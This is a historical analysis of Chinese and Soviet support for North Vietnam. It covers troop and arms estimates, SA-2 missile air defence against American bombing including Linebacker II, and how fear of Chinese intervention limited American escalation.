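The peak of 170,000 is harder to accept. If that many Chinese were in North Vietnam at once and about 20,000 of them were gunners, the other 150,000 must have been nearly all the engineers who ever served there. The CIA would then have missed more than 100,000 men, although it was following engineer units closely enough to note in late November 1967 that one of the five major units it counted might be moving. The peak is also suspiciously identical to Villard's total for engineers, and somebody may have confused the two. For late 1967, 50,000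 to 60,000 seems a safer guess.

### How many Vietnamese soldiers the Chinese freed

Shao and Zhang argue that the Chinese deployment freed large numbers of Vietnamese to fight in the South. They also report that Le Duan said the Chinese who died might have saved two or three million Vietnamese lives. This must have been flattery, since North Vietnam had about 18 million people.

The possible effect of the Chinese troops is easier to judge against the size of the People's Army. On 1 November 1967 the CIA put it at 447,000 men, with 374,000 in the North, about 54,000 in South Vietnam and at least 18,000 in Laos. Fifty thousand Chinese would have equalled 11 percent of the whole army, but nearly as many men as Hanoi had in its own units in the South. At 170,000, the Chinese would have equalled 38 percent of the army and outnumbered the northern troops in the South by three to one. If every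 Chinese soldier freed one Vietnamese soldier for the front, the effect was very large even on the lower count.

But few of the exchanges can have worked like that. Most of the Chinese were engineers, who mainly replaced civilians. The bombing kept between 575,000 and 700,000 North Vietnamese busy, about half of them part-time, and some 72,000 worked full-time repairing roads and railways. The CIA thought the Vietnamese whom the Chinese freed went to maintain the supply routes into Laos and South Vietnam, which fits what Zhou had told his generals. The Chinese gunners replaced soldiers more directly, but they numbered only 16,000, compared with 93,000 Vietnamese in air defence.

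North Vietnam was not short of men in 1967 either. About 115,000 fit youths reached draft age each year, so 50,000 Chinese equalled less than half of one year's intake. Two-thirds of the labour force worked on the land, where many had too little to do. The CIA calculated that taking another 100,000 men from the rice fields would reduce the harvest by less than 2 percent. North Vietnam had expanded its forces from about 250,000 in mid-1965 to at least 470,000 without needing full mobilisation. The latter figure comes from the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967) and is slightly higher than the agency's count for November.

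A shortage of experienced leaders and skilled workers limited how many soldiers North Vietnam could train and send south. Chinese railway engineers and trained gun crews were therefore more useful than the same number of labourers. Even so, the People's Army reached 1.2 million men by 1975, five years after the main Chinese force had left. Without the Chinese, Hanoi could probably still have found the soldiers it sent south in 1967, but it would have found it harder to keep the railways open.

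### Rifles, shells and trucks

Chinese weapons, but not Chinese soldiers, reached the fighting in the South. According to the CIA, Soviet military aid went mainly into air defence, while Chinese aid built up the ground forces and sustained the war in the South. China also set up a secret shipping line from Hainan to islands off central Vietnam, and supplies went from there to the southern insurgents.

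The table shows the deliveries Shao and Zhang report. They give 1966 deliveries only as percentages of the 1965 figures, so the table's numbers for that year are approximate. The 1967 figures for firearms and artillery are the total for 1967 and 1968 minus the 1968 figure, and the 1967 figure for shells is calculated from a percentage.

| Year | Firearms | Artillery pieces | Shells | Bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
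| 1964 | 80,500 | 1,205 | 335,000 | 25 million |
| 1965 | 220,767 | 4,439 | 1.8 million | 114 million |
| 1966 | about 141,000 | about 3,360 | about 1.06 million | none given |
| 1967 | 146,600 | 3,984 | about 1.36 million | none given |
| 1968 | 219,899 | 7,087 | 2.08 million | 248 million |
| 1969 | 139,900 | 3,906 | 1.35 million | 119 million |
| 1970 | 101,800 | 2,212 | 397,000 | 29 million |
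| 1971–1973, total | none given | 27,048 | 6.32 million | none given |
| 1974 | 70% of 1973 | 64% of 1973 | 62% of 1973 | 75% of 1973 |
| 1975 | 60% of 1973 | 49% of 1973 | 43% of 1973 | 50% of 1973 |

China's politics and its relations with Hanoi, Moscow and Washington explain much of the rise and fall in its shipments. China sent about 1.05 million firearms from 1964 to 1970. The 1965 shipments alone could have given a new weapon to almost nine in ten of the men then in the North Vietnamese forces, though many of the weapons went to the Viet Cong or the militia instead.

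China sent the most heavy weapons after its troops had gone home. From 1971 to 1973 it supplied an average of about 9,000 artillery pieces a year, and a total of 13,979 trucks, 420 tanks and 100 naval vessels. Hanoi was by then fighting a more conventional war and had lost much of its equipment in the 1972 offensive. It often asked for more than Chinese factories could make, so Beijing took weapons from its own army. China also laid a temporary 159-kilometre pipeline from its border province of Guangxi after the Americans mined North Vietnam's ports. The pipeline had carried more than 41 million gallons of petrol and diesel by February 1973.

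These yearly counts come from a 1989 book by two Chinese military historians, Li Ke and Hao Shengzhang. The book disappeared from circulation soon after publication, amid allegations that it revealed confidential information, so they probably did not invent the figures for propaganda. But the CIA recorded only 320 Chinese artillery pieces in 1965, against the book's 4,439. The Chinese total probably includes mortars and other light weapons that the CIA listed with small arms. The same problem affects the earlier period, for which Zhai gives more than 10,000 artillery pieces (1956–1963) and Villard gives 2,730 (1955–1963). Shao and Zhang list 1,210 aircraft for 1973, which must be a mistake, since the CIA counted 20 from China in the two and a half years to mid-1967.

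### What the aid was worth

China's official history values its aid to Vietnam from the 1950s to 1975 at 20.36 billion yuan, of which 1.4 billion was in interest-free loans. Shao and Zhang put the total at more than 20 billion US dollars at contemporary exchange rates, including the cost of the Chinese troops.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. The official rate was about 2.46 yuan to the dollar until 1971 and slightly under 2 by 1975, so 20.36 billion yuan was worth between 8 and 11 billion dollars. The troops would have to account for the remaining 9 to 12 billion, or roughly $30,000 for each of the 320,000 men. By comparison, the CIA valued all Soviet and Chinese military aid from 1965 to mid-1967, including jets and missiles, at $1.055 billion. The dollar figure may come from someone mistaking yuan for dollars. Without a breakdown of what the deployment cost, the yuan figure is the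 better one to use.

Even that total is uncertain, because Shao and Zhang do not say whether the official figure counts pledges or deliveries, and China did not always deliver what it pledged. In 1966, as the Cultural Revolution disrupted its economy, China provided only 100 million of the 600 million yuan it had pledged for economic and technical aid, and carried the rest over to the next year. The aid Shao and Zhang list for 1971 to 1974 comes to about 8 billion yuan for Hanoi, plus 2 billion in 1974 for the Provisional Revolutionary Government in the South. If these sums are right, about half of all the aid was for those four years.

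The CIA put Chinese aid from 1965 to mid-1967 at $390 million, of which $225 million was military. The total was slightly less than a quarter of what North Vietnam received from all communist countries in that period. But dollar values make the Soviet share look larger because a missile costs far more than a rifle, and the infantry in the South needed rifles and bullets more than missiles.

### The road builders in Laos

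China sent a separate force to northern Laos, where it supported the Pathet Lao, the Lao communists allied with Hanoi. *Chinese soldiers in Laos* (2024) reports that more than 100,000 served there between 1961 and 1978. Most arrived after August 1968, when Mao ordered 20,000 soldiers to the road-building headquarters. The engineers wore plain grey clothes and the combat troops wore Pathet Lao uniforms. Many recruits learned where they were going only after two months of training.

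They built seven main roads totalling 822 kilometres, and finished the last in April 1978, three years after the war ended. The roads ran through northern Laos, far from the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the southeast. They carried supplies to the Pathet Lao and improved the links between China, northern Laos and North Vietnam. Anti-aircraft units protected the builders. Veterans remember an attack at Muang Khoua on 14 May 1971, when American fighter-bombers hit the guns, their radar and an ammunition store.

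China kept the operation secret for decades. Villard wrote in 2020 that there was no evidence of Chinese troops in Laos, but in 2017 President Xi Jinping had publicly honoured more than 200 Chinese who died there. The rest of what is known comes largely from the memoirs of junior officers and soldiers, because the high command's orders and reports are still classified. The memoirs are good evidence of what the units did, but there is no independent count, like the CIA's in North Vietnam, against which to check the total of 100,000.

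## Soviet missiles, radars and fighters in the defence of North Vietnam

On 17 November 1964, more than three months before Rolling Thunder began, the Politburo in Moscow decided to send Hanoi more help, including radars, fighters, air-defence weapons and military personnel, according to Drenkowski and Grau in *Patterns and Predictability*. Drenkowski flew bombers and fighters in the war, and Grau translated the Soviet advisers' reports. Chinese gunners helped guard the railways north of Hanoi, but the missiles were Soviet. The main one was the S-75, a radar-guided surface-to-air missile known in the West as the SA-2. It had brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960.

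### How an SA-2 battalion fired

Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a history for the US Air Force, describes the equipment and how it worked. A battalion had six launchers, eighteen missiles, two radars, a computer and generators, and needed about 25 vehicles to move them. It fired in four steps:

1. The first radar, usually a type that Western intelligence called Spoon Rest, picked up aircraft as far as 115 miles away.
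2. At about 40 miles the second radar, Fan Song, began to track the target. One of its antennas scanned from side to side to find direction and distance, and the other scanned up and down to find height. The crew needed about 75 seconds to acquire a target, lock on and launch.
3. Within four seconds of launch, the battalion began sending radio commands to a receiver in the missile's tail. Fan Song followed both the aircraft and a beacon on the missile, and the computer steered the missile towards the point where their paths would cross.
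4. After about 23 seconds, a last command armed the 420-pound warhead, and a fuse set it off when it came close to the aircraft. The blast could destroy an aircraft 150 to 200 feet away. A missile that missed blew itself up about a minute after launch.

The missile had a range of about 20 miles, but in 1965 it could not hit anything below 3,000 feet or within six miles of the launcher. A battalion could fire several missiles at five-second intervals, but only at one target at a time. The Fan Song radar doubled its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and the guidance signal confirmed that a missile was in the air. A pilot with the right receiver could detect both and make a diving or climbing turn too tight for the missile to follow.

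### The first kill and the Soviet crews

On the morning of 24 July 1965, four American F-4C Phantom fighters were flying at 23,000 feet about 40 miles west of Hanoi to protect a bombing raid. A reconnaissance plane detected a Fan Song radar signal and radioed a warning. Soon one of the pilots saw two missiles climbing fast towards the formation. The first exploded under the Phantom on the far side, which rolled over and fell in flames. One of its two crew members died, and the other spent almost eight years as a prisoner. Fragments of the first missile hit all three of the other Phantoms, but they escaped the second.

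Soviet soldiers almost certainly fired those missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Assessment of North Vietnamese Air Defense Actions Against US Aircraft* (1973) is a translation of an article that Colonel A. Gryaznov wrote for a secret Soviet military journal in 1967. He dates independent firing by Vietnamese crews to 1966 and complains that they began it with too little practice. Nguyen Van Phiet, then a young lieutenant, went to the Soviet Union in 1965 with about 1,000 other Vietnamese, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Missile Men of North Vietnam*. Their course lasted nine months, at fourteen hours a day and seven days a week, so they cannot have been ready by that July. Phiet finished by firing at two unmanned aircraft. When he fired his first missile in combat, in October 1966, Soviet advisers were still watching.

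Nguyen Dinh Kien, who had been studying agricultural engineering, trained on the SA-2 for only four months before he joined a battalion south of Hanoi. Soviet technicians came once a month to check the equipment and answer questions.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Crucible of Vietnam* (2013) dates the training of North Vietnamese fighter pilots from the late 1950s. Some learned Russian and attended ground school at Bataysk, in southern Russia, then learned to fly at Primorsko-Akhtarsk. The Soviets overlooked their accidents and gave them priority over Hungarian and Cuban trainees because Hanoi needed them back quickly. Others learned to fly the MiG-17, an older Soviet-designed jet, in China.

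Three days after the first kill, 46 American F-105 fighter-bombers attacked two missile sites and nearby barracks. They came in at 50 to 100 feet, well below the missiles' reach, and gunners shot down four of them. A fifth was badly damaged and collided with its escort on the way home, bringing the losses to six. Photographs later suggested that one of the missile sites might have been a decoy. In August, navy pilots tried the same low approach and lost five aircraft without finding a launcher.

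### Missiles, guns and fighters together

Those raids failed because pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within range of the guns. Heavy machine guns were effective up to 3,000 or 4,500 feet, 37 mm guns up to 5,500 feet and 57 mm guns up to almost 20,000 feet. Infantrymen also fired rifle barrages into the path of low-flying aircraft. Nalty attributes 90 percent of American losses between March and December 1965 to machine guns and to 37 mm and 57 mm guns. Gryaznov attributes a similar share of the aircraft Hanoi claimed to have shot down that year, 87 percent, to antiaircraft guns and machine guns, and explains that the missiles had forced the Americans down into the guns' range.

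The fighters attacked aircraft that were already avoiding missiles and shells. On 4 April 1965, four MiG-17s dived on a group of F-105s sent to bomb the Thanh Hoa bridge, shot down two and left. By the end of the year, Vietnamese pilots had received the supersonic MiG-21, which carried heat-seeking missiles. Ground controllers used radar to direct the MiGs into fast single passes, preferably from behind. A fighter-bomber pilot who wanted to dodge or fight them usually had to drop his bombs first.

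American countermeasures against one of these weapons often made another more dangerous. From late 1966, fighter-bombers carried jamming pods, transmitters under the wings that filled the Fan Song operator's screen with noise. With the pods they could attack from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, beyond the reach of most of the light guns. But the pods worked best when several aircraft flew level in a wide, fixed formation, because a steep turn pointed the jamming away from the ground. Pilots also needed to turn to look behind them for MiGs, but could make only shallow turns. Merrill McPeak, a pilot in the war who later led the US Air Force, thought the compromises needed against missiles made aircraft more vulnerable to guns and fighters.

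The North Vietnamese did not always coordinate their fighters, guns and missiles well. On 14 July 1966, American fighters hiding behind a mountain crest surprised two MiG-21s near their own airfield and shot both down. The gunners below had orders not to fire because friendly aircraft were in the air. On other occasions, missile crews shot down returning MiGs because they had been told about them late or not at all.

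### Ambush, concentration and jamming

The CIA's *Soviet Assessment of the Effectiveness of North Vietnamese SA-2 Missile Units* (1973) translates another secret article from 1967, by Lieutenant General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the Soviet Union's air-defence missile troops. He writes that the first battalions fought by ambush, hiding along a likely American route, firing, and moving on at night. Hanoi also liked missiles to appear in remote provinces because this encouraged the people there. Vikhor reports that the crews used only 1.25 missiles for each aircraft they shot down in this period. However, a move of 20 to 25 miles took ten to fifteen hours, during which the battalion could not fire.

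Ambushes also left the cities exposed. In mid-1966 American aircraft bombed fuel tanks around Hanoi and Haiphong without effective opposition from missiles, because more than half of the combat-ready missile battalions were over 75 miles away. From July the North Vietnamese concentrated their missiles in a ring around the two cities and placed all their fighters inside it. This made the defences harder to penetrate, but the missile sites became easier to map, and a captured American airman was carrying a chart that showed them quite accurately, along with the area each could cover at different heights.

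By then the Americans had found several ways to spoil the crews' aim. Pilots crossed the defended zone at 5,000 to 6,500 feet. When their receivers or a distant observation aircraft warned them of a launch, they dived to about 1,000 feet and turned 90 degrees or more. Vikhor found that pilots began to manoeuvre within two to eight seconds of the signal in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

The Americans also attacked the radars. Two-seat aircraft known as Wild Weasels carried receivers that could locate a Fan Song radar, and from April 1966 they fired the Shrike, a missile that homed on radar signals. The work was dangerous, and by mid-August only four of the eleven newest Wild Weasels could still fly. Nalty reports that the first 107 Shrikes scored one confirmed hit and 38 probable ones.

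A radar crew could usually defeat a Shrike by ceasing to transmit. Vikhor recommended turning the antenna slowly aside for two or three seconds, then cutting the transmission while leaving the set running, so that the Shrike drifted off course. But a battalion could not guide its own missiles while its radar was not transmitting, so even a Shrike that missed might save a bomber. Crews learned to take early tracking data from other radars and to transmit for three minutes or less instead of ten or twelve.

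The missile crews also became skilled at hiding. They wetted the ground around the launchers to keep down the dust, left grass on the tracks and set off explosives at dummy sites to imitate launches. A quarter of American strikes on missile positions hit dummies or sites that the battalions had already left. Digging in well also mattered because one exploding missile could damage others. In March 1966, rocket fragments set fire to a missile on its launcher, and its warhead exploded and damaged four more.

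Jamming was harder to overcome. After American aircraft began carrying jamming pods, some operators aimed at the centre of the noise and worked out the range by comparing bearings from widely separated radars. They also shifted Fan Song to slightly lower frequencies, and in November 1967 missiles brought down eight aircraft in four days. The Americans retuned the pods and spread out their formations. In December they also began jamming the missiles' beacons. Between then and April 1968, the North Vietnamese fired about 495 missiles at F-105s on Wild Weasel missions and shot down only three.

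### Who should choose the target

Vikhor mainly criticised the North Vietnamese for letting each battalion fight on its own. Regimental commanders told battalions which sector to watch, and the battalion commanders chose their own targets. The regiments had little choice, since their command posts could process battalion radar data only when a single target was present. Warnings also came late, and battalions failed to fire at up to half of the aircraft they might have engaged.

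In heavy raids on Hanoi and Haiphong, when four or five aircraft arrived every minute, the missiles were only about half as effective as against single aircraft and small groups. Most battalions fired hurriedly at the shortest permitted range, and some attackers drew no fire. Battalions also fired too many missiles at other targets. In November 1966, six battalions launched twelve missiles at two reconnaissance drones. The first battalion to fire had already destroyed both, and eight of the missiles flew toward falling wreckage.

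Vikhor wanted automated command posts that could assign targets quickly, and Soviet doctrine at home was moving in the same direction. The waste he describes was real, but his evidence for central control is mixed. The battalions in ambush, which usually had no communications with the main grouping, had the best results per missile, although they had the advantage of surprise and faced little jamming.

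Figures from December 1972 are a fairer test, because by then several battalions often fired together at one target. According to the Soviet advisers' report that Drenkowski and Grau translate, battalions firing this way shot down 13 B-52 bombers with 98 missiles. That is 7.5 missiles per claimed bomber, barely better than the overall average of 7.9. When more than three battalions joined in, their commanders could not control the fire.

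### How many aircraft the missiles shot down

Vikhor credits the missiles with shooting down about 530 American aircraft by 1 September 1967, far more than American records imply. The table compares Gryaznov's yearly count with American figures for missiles launched per aircraft lost. The American figures for 1965 and 1968 come from the historian Kenneth Werrell, cited in Smithsonian magazine, and those for 1966 and 1967 come from Nalty.

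| Period | Aircraft claimed for missiles | Missiles per aircraft, Soviet count | Missiles per aircraft, American count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 93 | 1.3 | nearly 18 |
| 1966 | 203 | 3.1 | 35 before the jamming pods |
| 1967, to 15 May | 101 | 4.8 | 60 with the pods |
| 1968 | none given | none given | 107 |

The two sides disagree much more about how many aircraft were shot down than about how many missiles were launched. The Soviet figures for 1965, 93 aircraft at 1.3 missiles each, imply about 120 launches. Werrell puts the American count at about 30 launches a month. If that average covers the roughly five months the missiles were in action, there were about 160 launches, and at 18 per aircraft they brought down about nine aircraft. The Soviet claim of 93 is roughly ten times as high.

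The gap was no smaller two years later. Vikhor's total is about 134 aircraft higher than Gryaznov's for mid-May, and all of these were supposedly shot down in three and a half months. The Americans counted some 220 launches a month in 1967 and 1968. At 60 missiles per aircraft shot down, that rate would have brought down about 13 in the same period.

Hanoi's claims for all weapons were also too high. By 15 May 1967 it claimed to have shot down about 1,900 aircraft over the North. That is more than the US Air Force lost in combat in all of Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1973, though the American figure excludes navy and marine losses. Gryaznov gives 291 aircraft shot down in the first four and a half months of 1967 alone. *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White 2014), a thesis by an American naval officer, counts 321 for the entire year.

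Honest mistakes can explain some of this. Several crews might claim the same aircraft, and an aircraft that seemed to be falling might fly home. Drenkowski and Grau think that the Soviets probably counted missiles accurately, since they had to replace them, but relied on Vietnamese reports of aircraft shot down. The Americans may have hidden some losses by writing off damaged aircraft later, but they could hardly have hidden nine out of ten that way.

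The US Air Force also exaggerated its claims. In January 1967, US Phantoms posing as bombers lured MiG-21s into a fight, and the US Air Force claimed seven in one day. Gryaznov, writing for Soviet officers who needed to learn from the defeat, admits the loss of five that day and two more on 6 January. Over the whole war, the US Air Force lost 67 aircraft to MiGs and counted 137 MiGs destroyed. By that count, the small North Vietnamese air force lost about two fighters for each aircraft it shot down.

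Even by the American count, the SA-2 was not a failure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, missiles shot down only 31 of the 334 F-105s lost in combat, and MiGs shot down 23. Guns shot down most of the rest, but many of those pilots were flying low because of the missiles.

### Bombs dropped early, escorts and accuracy

The defences also reduced the number of bombs that reached their targets. On 18 August 1966, four MiG-17s met eight F-105s and shot down one. The other seven then jettisoned their bombs and went home, so none of the eight completed its bombing run.

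Protecting the bombers took many more aircraft. In December 1966 the Americans sent 120 to 140 aircraft on each of four raids near Hanoi, but Gryaznov estimates that no more than 30 percent attacked targets on the ground. The others jammed radars, hunted missile sites, took photographs, acted as decoys or watched for MiGs. Since the Americans could not know where a few dozen MiGs would appear, they needed patrols to protect every kind of mission, including rescues.

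Most American aircraft stayed out of the missile zone around Hanoi and Haiphong. The Soviets counted 30,946 American sorties over the North between July 1966 and January 1967, of which only 1,302, about 4 percent, entered the zone. Washington's limits on targets were doubtless one reason. Gryaznov's further claim that the defenders destroyed 382 of those 1,302 aircraft is not credible.

The effect of jamming pods on bombing accuracy is less clear. Pilots using them sometimes had to dive at 30 degrees instead of the ideal 45 to 60, because changing position for a steeper dive broke up the formation. Yet a general who commanded an F-105 wing reported that the pods had made bombing more accurate, since his pilots no longer had to come in low and climb over the target under fire. Nalty suspects that low-level bombing had been precise mainly on the practice range.

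By 1972 the Americans were losing fewer aircraft per sortie. White counts 95 losses in Linebacker I, the bombing campaign from May to October, or one for every 777 sorties, compared with one for every 591 in 1967. An earlier study by John T. Smith had found that the loss rate rose, but White recalculated it from declassified reports. North Vietnam's air defences had grown in the meantime, so he attributes the improvement to American tactics, aircraft and weapons.

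### The B-52s over Hanoi, December 1972

Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against Hanoi on 18 December 1972, after the peace talks broke down. The campaign, Linebacker II, had eleven nights of bombing, with a pause at Christmas. The table gives the numbers of bombers and the official losses, as reported by Drenkowski and Grau.

| Night | Main targets | B-52s | Shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 December | Hanoi | 129 | 3 |
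| 19–20 December | Hanoi | 93 | 0 |
| 20–21 December | Hanoi | 72 | 6 |
| 21–22 December | Hanoi | 30 | 2 |
| 22–25 December, three nights | Haiphong and areas outside Hanoi | 90 | 0 |
| 26–27 December | Hanoi, Haiphong and Thai Nguyen | 120 | 2 |
| 27–28 December | Hanoi and the area to its north | 60 | 2 |
| 28–29 December | Hanoi | 60 | 0 |
| 29–30 December | Missile stores and railway yards outside Hanoi | 60 | 0 |

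The bombers' headquarters in Nebraska planned the early raids and sent one wave after another along the same route at the same height. Crews tested their jammers on the way in, which alerted radar operators about half an hour before the bombs fell. The steep turn they made after bombing, a habit from training for nuclear war, pointed their jamming antennas away from the missile sites below. On the third night, headquarters called off the second wave after the first had lost three aircraft, but sent in the third wave on the same course.

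The missile crews also improved their methods. Some switched the radar on only for five to seven seconds before launch and again for the last 15 to 18 seconds of the missile's flight. Soviet advisers credited them with shooting down three B-52s in seven attempts this way. The advisers also found that crews who fired the prescribed three missiles at a bomber did much better than those who fired two, but only five of the 135 firings used three. North Vietnamese sources report that the battalions were running short of assembled missiles.

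After the first four nights, the Americans kept the B-52s away from Hanoi for several days. By the time the bombers returned on the 26th, commanders on Guam had taken over most of the planning. That night 120 bombers attacked within fifteen minutes, from several directions and at different heights, and two were lost. MiG pilots could do little at night, since only thirteen MiG-21 pilots had trained for it. The Soviet report credits them with shooting down two B-52s, while Drenkowski and Grau list one and Nalty describes their attacks as unsuccessful.

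The official total is 15 B-52s shot down and nine damaged, plus ten other aircraft lost. At various times the Air Force gave the press a figure of 17 and Congress a figure of 13. Hanoi claims 34 B-52s. Drenkowski and Grau estimate that 22 to 27 were lost, largely because Drenkowski saw nine wrecked B-52s at their base in Thailand shortly afterwards, and their crews told him all nine had been hit in these raids. A later historian, Marshall Michel, also counted nine damaged bombers but judged the damage to six minor.

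Some of the dispute is therefore about whether to count a bomber that landed but never flew again. Fifteen remains the best figure for bombers shot down. The number written off was probably higher, but nobody has shown that it reached 22. General Anatoly Khyupenen, the chief of the Soviet advisers, wrote that the Americans admitted losing 22, but he apparently took the number from Drenkowski, so his account is not independent evidence for it.

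The number of missiles is just as uncertain. The Soviet count of 244 fired at B-52s is about 16 for each of the 15 bombers. The US Air Force reported 800 to 1,000 launches against all aircraft, and Smithsonian magazine cites 1,242. These figures would raise the ratio to between 53 and 83. Crews could easily count the same missile several times, and American receivers sometimes picked up launch signals when no missile followed.

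The United States lost fifteen B-52s in just over 700 sorties, a rate of about 2 percent, but it had only 150 to 200 available for the raids, so it lost 7.5 to 10 percent of them in under two weeks. Hanoi celebrated a "Dien Bien Phu of the air", but the bombers got through on every night they were sent, and by the end the defenders were firing few missiles at them. Clay Mountcastle, an American air-defence officer who reviewed Drenkowski and Grau's study, argued that an air defence should be judged by whether it saves its targets. By that test, the missiles did more for North Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, when they kept most aircraft at a distance, than they did during the B-52 raids.

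### What the Soviet Union supplied

American intelligence counted seven SA-2 sites at the end of July 1965, 20 to 25 battalions in 1967 and 45 in 1972. Khyupenen's report gives 36 for December 1972. Estimates of anti-aircraft guns are much less reliable. The US Air Force estimated that the North had almost 8,000 in spring 1967 and 884 five years later. Hanoi had disbanded some units, but much of the drop in the estimate came from better intelligence.

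Khyupenen lists 187 North Vietnamese fighters in December 1972, including Chinese-made MiG-19s that took no part in the battle. Only 71 were ready for combat. Earlier in the war, in spring 1968, as few as fifteen fighters were flying from North Vietnamese airfields, while more than 100 were safe at bases in China.

Drenkowski and Grau put the number of Soviet personnel who served in Indochina at about 15,000. Most of the advisers were air-defence officers. They wore North Vietnamese uniforms and occasionally fought. The 15,000 figure does not separate those who fired weapons from those who taught or did repairs. Like China's 320,000, it covers the whole war, so it does not show how many were there at once.

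The value of Soviet military aid is even harder to establish. Subtracting China's share from the CIA's total for military aid between 1965 and mid-1967 leaves about $830 million for the Soviet Union. That is roughly $330 million a year, but deliveries rose and fell with the bombing, so this rate is not a reliable guide to the whole war.

Soviet advisers told Kien's crew that each SA-2 cost the equivalent of about $100,000. When it took 18 missiles to shoot down an aircraft, the Soviet Union spent $1.8 million on missiles to destroy a Phantom worth about $2 million. At the 1968 rate of 107 missiles per aircraft, it spent almost $11 million. North Vietnam could not have sustained this spending itself.

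The Soviet Union supplied the SA-2 generously but held back newer weapons. The SA-2 had entered Soviet service in 1957 and was close to obsolete by 1972. By then North Vietnamese crews were training in the Soviet Union on the more modern SA-3, but according to Michel, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev decided not to send it yet. Drenkowski believed his unit had met SA-3s that autumn, but Michel firmly denies that any were in North Vietnam.

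## How fear of Chinese intervention limited American escalation

Soviet missiles increased American losses in the bombing of North Vietnam, but they could not have stopped an American army from marching on Hanoi. The United States never sent one, and a major reason was that President Johnson and his advisers expected China to fight it, as it had in Korea.

### The Korean precedent

In the autumn of 1950 an American-led army was defeating North Korea and preparing to cross the 38th parallel, the prewar border between North and South. On 3 October Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed it. Officials in Washington distrusted Panikkar and thought the message was a bluff. Later that month a small Chinese force attacked in North Korea and then broke off. Walton (2002), whose *Washington Deterred* sharply criticizes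 American caution in Vietnam, thinks this was probably another warning. American commanders still considered a massive attack unlikely. In late November the main Chinese force attacked and routed most of the US Army's units in the north.

Chinese troops suffered enormous casualties in Korea, including one of Mao's sons, and never drove the Americans out. But around 36,000 Americans also died, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when China attacked in 1950. Harry Summers, a retired colonel, told Walton that the attack had greatly shocked Rusk and made him wary of invading North Vietnam.

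Washington took Chinese warnings more seriously the second time. In *The Great Powers and Vietnam*, a news broadcast of 25 March, Downs (1965) reported that some officials had called Chinese and Soviet threats a bluff over the past day. He said that Johnson corrected them at a cabinet meeting that afternoon and that the government's specialists were studying the threats closely.

### Warnings and reassurances, 1964–1966

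By June 1964 Mao feared an American invasion. According to Shao and Zhang, China had placed too few troops near the Korean border at the start of the Korean War, so after the first American air strikes on North Vietnam, in August 1964, it moved units into Yunnan, Guangxi, Guangdong and Hunan, the provinces closest to Vietnam. A newspaper report from that December, *China Threatens Severe Bashing* (Papers Past), quotes a Chinese statement that the Chinese people regarded American aggression against Vietnam as aggression against China.

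Zhou also tried to reach Johnson privately. On 2 April 1965 he met Ayub Khan, the president of Pakistan, who was due to visit Washington. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou said that China would not start a war with the United States but would resist to the end if the Americans forced one on it. On 16 May he told two envoys of the National Liberation Front that he had given Ayub four sentences to deliver. The Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965) records them, in substance, as follows:

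1. China would never launch a war against the United States.
2. China's deeds matched its words, and it would go to Vietnam if Vietnam was in need, as it had gone to Korea.
3. China was ready.
4. If the United States extended the war to Chinese territory, the war would have no limits.

Johnson postponed Ayub's visit, and Zhou turned to other messengers. On 28 May he told Subandrio, Indonesia's first deputy prime minister, that he had repeated the four sentences to many foreign friends. But the second sentence is weaker in the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai and Indonesian Prime Minister Subandrio*, where Zhou promises only that China will honour what it has said, and cites Korea as evidence. The pledge to go to Vietnam is missing, and he may have added it to the other version for his Vietnamese guests.

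The message reached Washington through Donald Hopson, the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, who received it from the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, on 31 May. A few days later Bundy told Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)*, that Ayub had not clearly conveyed the earlier version. Bundy found Chen tough about Hanoi's resolve and about how far China would go once it was in a war, but Chen also seemed to be saying that China would stay out unless the Americans attacked China itself. Bundy told the British that they could let Chen know Washington had received the message.

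In April, Zhou had told Ne Win, the ruler of Burma, that an American ground attack on North Vietnam would bring in the Chinese army. He told Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia that China would send no troops to the North as long as American and South Vietnamese forces stayed below the 17th parallel. Even so, Chinese engineers began arriving in June. Cohen (1965), in *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*, a CIA study dated 9 June, concluded that Chinese ground troops would definitely fight if the United States sent large ground forces across the parallel and Hanoi, unable to cope, asked for help. Cohen thought they might or might not enter Vietnam if the Americans only bombed bases in China. Within about a week of each other, Bundy and Cohen therefore had different views of which border the Americans could not cross without bringing China into the war. Bundy understood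 it to be China's, and Cohen thought it was North Vietnam's.

China also had to convince the Americans that they could avoid a war by holding back. If the Americans believed Chinese troops were about to intervene anyway, they might bomb Chinese bases first. In February 1965, just after the first air strikes of that year, the Chinese foreign ministry arranged for a French news-agency correspondent to tour the border with Vietnam. An official told him the visit was meant to show that China was not preparing to intervene. The correspondent told American officials that he had seen no military activity. He saw only what his hosts showed him, so his account does not contradict the evidence that units had moved into the border provinces.

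On 25 March the main party newspaper, *People's Daily*, declared that China was ready to send men to fight in South Vietnam whenever the South Vietnamese wanted them. The same day, Chinese sources in Beijing told a Japanese correspondent that it was not yet time to do so. They said China would intervene only if it feared that American ground troops would sweep through all of Vietnam, including the North.

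Cohen thought that vagueness weakened China's public threats. They were most explicit about a ground invasion, which was then unlikely, and least explicit about bombing, which was already happening. The threats did not prevent the air strikes of August 1964 or Rolling Thunder. Cohen believed that by March 1965 Chinese leaders had largely given up on preventing raids on North Vietnam and were more worried about raids on China.

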